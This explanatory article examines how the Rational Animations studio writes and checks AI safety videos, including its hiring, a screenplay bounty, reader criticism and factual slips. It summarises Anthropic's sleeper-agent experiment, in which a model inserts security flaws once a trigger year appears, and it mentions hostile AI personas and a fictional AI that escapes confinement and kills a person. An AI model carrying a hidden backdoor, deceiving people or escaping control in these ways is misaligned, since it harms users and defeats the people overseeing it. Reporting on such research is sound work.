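By July 2023 the studio had two consistently active writers, and Ascani was the only one producing scripts about AI safety. Most of the other writers were inactive at any given time. Ascani was happy with that, but the growing animation team would soon use scripts much faster, so he also wanted a writer he could rely on. Rational Animations (2023) offered an AI safety scriptwriter $50 to $150 an hour. Writers on the top rate were limited to 10 hours a week for at least the first few months. At that limit, they would earn as much as the 2022 script contest's $5,000 prize in less than a month.

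Ascani also advertised for someone to write YouTube Shorts about current events in AI, because long videos are made too slowly to keep up with them. This plan doesn't seem to have lasted, since OutlierKit found in August 2026 that nearly all the channel's recent uploads were long videos.

Ascani did not announce whom he hired, but credits in later posts give a rough idea. Allen Liu, the probable contest winner, was the primary scriptwriter for two 2025 videos, one on dangerous knowledge and one on how quickly AI might automate mental work. Arthur Frost rewrote *That Alien Message*. John Burden and a forum user called markov wrote a July 2025 script with Ascani about supervising AIs that are smarter than their supervisors, and Burden was the main author of another script a month later. At least four people besides Ascani had written about AI for the channel by mid-2025, but it is unclear how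 many of them worked regular hours.

The credits are also incomplete. Some posts name no scriptwriter, and Writer complained that co-authors disappear when he copies a post from one forum to the other.

### A screenplay with a bounty

In October 2023 Frost was working with Jamie Wahls on a science fiction comedy in several episodes, in which two men, Brad and Dan, have a stolen AI prototype that carries out their requests in disastrous ways. Rational Animations published the 42-page draft and offered money for criticism while the script was still easy to change. Feedback that made the writers redo at least two episodes from scratch would earn $500. A smaller improvement in entertainment value or credibility would earn $100, and any other minor change would earn $25, except for grammar corrections. Ascani admitted that the terms were vague and promised to err on the side of overpaying.

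The draft received six comments on LessWrong, and some readers left notes in the document. Writer made the same offer on the EA Forum, where nobody replied.

Several comments were about plausibility. When Dan and Brad ask the AI to stop an internet troll's comments, it hijacks a military drone and kills him. One reader pointed out that breaking his computer would be easier. Another thought the joke might not be funny by 2025, when viewers could ask a chatbot the same thing and watch it install a suitable plugin. Two readers didn't believe that the AI could escape from a sealed room through a handful of QR codes. They were right, because one code holds at most about three kilobytes, and even a small model with a billion parameters would need several hundred thousand codes.

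The most serious criticism was about the premise. Late in the story, viewers learn that the AI's makers designed it to misbehave, as a test. One reader objected that a typical viewer would conclude that only reckless developers have anything to fear, and that people who try to build a safe AI will succeed. This reader believed the opposite, and thought it was the most important thing the public could learn from such a series. Fixing this would presumably have meant rewriting more than two episodes.

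The readers disagreed about how much the characters should explain. One wanted someone to give a short speech about AIs lacking human values while nuclear weapons destroy civilisation. Others found a hint about the AI's later behaviour too blatant, or called the reveal of its plan to crash the American economy a "rapid-fire exposition dump". Another suggested putting the explanations in a companion podcast, which would leave the writers free to be funny.

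Ascani has not reported which suggestions the writers used or whom he paid, and he has not announced a finished series. The studio released two stories about AI in 2024, *That Alien Message* and *The King and the Golem*, both based on existing texts.

### The apology and the studio's own checks

Those two stories were among the eight videos Rational Animations released in 2024, four of which were on AI safety. The other two AI safety videos covered older papers. In January 2025 the studio began a video post with an apology from Ascani, who had wanted to publish more technical AI safety videos in 2024. He blamed slow production and wrote that the studio was changing its process to make more videos on the same budget and keep up with new research.

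The script below the apology is about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. The script starts with the example of human evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and gave them a desire for sex and sweet food, but people today use contraception and eat too much ice cream. The narrator then describes CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to run right and later ignored coins placed elsewhere.

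The posted script includes a planning note just before the part about CoinRun: "Objective: chain the intuition into a concrete ML scenario, and introduce 2D robustness". ("ML" is machine learning, and "2D robustness" means judging separately whether an AI's skills and its goals survive a change of environment.) The writer evidently decided what this part had to achieve before writing the narration, and probably planned the other parts the same way.

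The script also has a slip that nobody corrected. It describes contraception as "a behavior once advantageous to evolution's goals", but the advantageous behaviour was sex, as the narrator explains a few paragraphs earlier. Readers on LessWrong left no comments, at least in the first six months, and the EA Forum copy received one compliment and an automatic summary.

Such mistakes get past the studio's own checks, which Ascani has described only briefly. He wrote in a later comment that scripts and storyboards go through "multiple rounds of feedback" and that the team tries hard to make everything true and not misleading. Storyboards need checking because artists can introduce a claim that isn't in the narration. He didn't say who gives the feedback, or whether the studio ever hired the fact-checker he had wanted in 2022.

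As far as the credits show, researchers don't always review videos about their own work either. Authors whom Liu cites reviewed his script on astronomical suffering, but the credits for Burden's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2025), about experiments by the AI company Anthropic, don't mention a reviewer from the company. Anthropic had trained a model to write safe code, but to insert security flaws once the year given in the prompt changed. Further safety training didn't remove this behaviour, but a simple measurement of the model's internal activity could detect it.

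Burden did include the main caveats. He explains that the researchers had shown the models how to reason deceptively, so it isn't surprising that the models did so. The detection method might also work less well on a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to.

### Comments after release

Most of the studio's requests for feedback come too late to change the video. YouTube does not let a channel replace the footage of a published video, so a comment on a video post can only lead to a note in the description or a better script next time. An error can be fixed in the video itself only if someone notices it in time, as happened with one script's claim that an AI safety course accepted applications on a rolling basis. The claim is marked "not true, corrected in-video" in the script.

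Most video posts get no comments. Writer published 20 posts on LessWrong between 27 September 2023 and 19 July 2025. Eighteen were about videos, and the other two were the screenplay bounty and an advertisement for the studio's services. In the summer of 2025, 12 of the 20 had no comments, including 11 of the video posts. The other seven video posts had 51 comments in total, more than half of them on the posts for *That Alien Message* and a video made with the campaign group ControlAI. The only later video post, for *AI Sleeper Agents* in August 2025, received no comments on the EA Forum except another automatic summary.

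Ascani sometimes hears criticism of research before there is a script about it, months earlier than he would if the criticism came after a video's release. In February 2025 he asked on LessWrong why nobody was discussing a new paper that seemed to show that language models have consistent preferences. habryka, who helps run the site, answered that it was a bad paper, written more to persuade than to inform. Ascani soon felt less impressed and "a little embarrassed" that he hadn't thought it through before posting.

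### The ControlAI video

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote the script of *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* with Frost. ControlAI tries to persuade governments to act on the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and the script adapts key points from *The Compendium*, a long online argument about that risk. ControlAI also gave several rounds of extensive feedback, according to the video post of 2 May 2025, *RA x ControlAI video*.

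ControlAI evidently also paid for the video. At the end of the full script, *RA x ControlAI video*, the narrator thanks the group and tells viewers, "It's because of their support that you can watch it now!" Neither side has published the amount. The arrangement resembles the client work Rational Animations had been advertising since March 2024, except that the studio released this video on its own channel.

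The narrator draws a line showing how AI has improved since 2019 and extends it into the future. It passes the point where AIs can design better AIs without human help, then the point where they surpass all of humanity combined, and ends at "incomprehensible machine gods". The narrator then goes back and covers each stretch in more detail. One viewer said the video goes along the line about four times and worried that newcomers would take this for a single story.

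The narrator says that people wiped out other species because they were busy reshaping the world and didn't bother to keep them around, and that humanity would probably go extinct for the same reason if AI reaches the top of the line. Another viewer objected that people had deliberately hunted the passenger pigeon to extinction and nearly done the same to the American buffalo. This is a fair point about those animals, though many other species did disappear because people cleared their habitat. Later in the script, builders who don't hate ants destroy an ant hill to put up a skyscraper. That example fits the argument better, and Frost and Miotti could have used it both times.

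The same viewer also doubted that a very intelligent AI would be so indifferent to people. A reader answered with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The two argued at length, but Ascani did not join in.

Ascani did reply to a reader who found a factual error. The script included the claim that "the founders of every top AI company" have spoken out about the extinction risk, but the reader knew of no such statement from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ascani admitted that they had written that part before DeepSeek became a "top lab" and failed to notice that it needed changing. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, so the sentence was probably at least three months old when the video came out.

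The most important objection was to the ending, in which the narrator asks viewers to join ControlAI. habryka thought the video was great but would have preferred a general overview of what people can do about AI risk, which he expected to age better and be less likely to betray viewers' trust.

Ascani agreed that a general ending would have aged better, but asked whether habryka had reservations about ControlAI and what he meant by betraying trust. habryka answered that he did have reservations about the group, and that he also opposed endings that promote a particular organisation as a general policy. He worried that viewers would move on to other ControlAI material and become angry about deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings of people). He thought the group might campaign against deepfakes mainly because a ban would slow down AI, without being open about that reason. Viewers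 who discovered this later would feel used, which would make it harder to cooperate on the larger risk. He added that LessWrong doesn't promote advertisements for particular organisations on its front page, although it had made an exception for its own fundraiser.

Ascani did not reply to this. He had been reluctant early on to send viewers to LessWrong, but by 2023 he was promising "many more calls to action" to increase the channel's impact. A campaign group, unlike a forum, wants as many newcomers as it can get, but habryka's worry about trust still applies. ControlAI had also helped to write the script, reviewed it and supported it financially, so it was in a poor position to question an ending that recruited for ControlAI, and only the studio's own staff could have done so.

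### The universal approximation theorem

Some viewers found a technical mistake in the same video. The narrator argues that AI should eventually match people at everything because "fundamental principles of computation" suggest that a large enough model could do any intellectual task a human can. As he says this, the universal approximation theorem appears on screen. According to the theorem, a neural network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

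One commenter called this dishonest. Polynomials and sums of sine waves can also approximate any such function, yet nobody expects a large enough polynomial to write novels. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't explain why a network trained on some examples should work on new ones, which the commenter thought far more important for an AI's abilities. The commenter withdrew the word "dishonest" after a second reader suggested that the studio might be honestly confused, as many people in machine learning are.

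A third reader thought the theorem proved even less than that, because it places no practical limit on the size of the network. The number of neurons can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which leaves enough space to store the right answer for every input in a table. A table for recognising handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels would need 2<sup>784</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, even if every pixel were only black or white. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real networks do the job with a tiny fraction of that space, and the theorem does not explain how.

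The third reader also sketched a better argument. A neural network of reasonable size can do anything a computer can do efficiently, because one can build the computer's logic circuits out of neurons. If human thinking is a computation of that kind, some network of reasonable size could perform it. This supports roughly what the narrator claims, though it still doesn't show that training would find the right network.

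Ascani conceded the point after August 2025, in a comment he called "very late". He wrote that the discussion seemed broadly correct to him and that the theorem had been "an honest mistake". The script's main author, presumably Frost, still disagreed when Ascani last asked him in May. Ascani didn't say whether he would add a correction to the video's description.

The posted script doesn't mention the theorem, so anyone who read it without watching the video would have seen only the vague phrase about principles of computation. People at the studio reviewed the storyboards as well as the script, but the theorem still ended up in the video. The team may have lacked someone who knew enough mathematics to object, or that person may have objected and failed to persuade the others.

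### The explainers of 2025 and 2026

Ascani partly kept the promise to make more technical videos. The studio released at least eight videos in 2025, about as many as in 2024, but seven were about AI, up from four.

Keeping up with research was harder. *AI Sleeper Agents* came out about a year and a half after Anthropic's paper, and the July script by markov, Burden and Ascani centred on an experiment from 2022. The next video that month, *How Misaligned AI Personas Lead to Human Extinction*, was based on a thread by Richard Ngo, who wrote *The King and the Golem*. It describes a scenario in which very capable AIs develop hostile personalities, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023 when it called itself Sydney. This is closer to how language models really misbehave than the literal-minded AI in Frost and Wahls's comedy.

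In December 2025 the studio turned to dangers that don't require an AI to have goals of its own. *AI could be a tool for global control* (2025) covers people who use AI to undermine democracy, attack infrastructure, make weapons or concentrate power, as well as accidents caused by bugs and a weak safety culture. Ascani did not publish a video post for it. After *AI Sleeper Agents*, his only new post on either forum was the notice about his search for board members.

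The studio was still releasing videos in July 2026. The most successful recent one, *Do they know that we know that they know?*, had 659,000 views by mid-August, 2.7 times the median for the channel's recent videos. Neither its script nor its writer's name appears on either forum, so it is unclear whether the people who wrote the 2025 explainers also wrote this one, or whether anyone outside the studio checked it.
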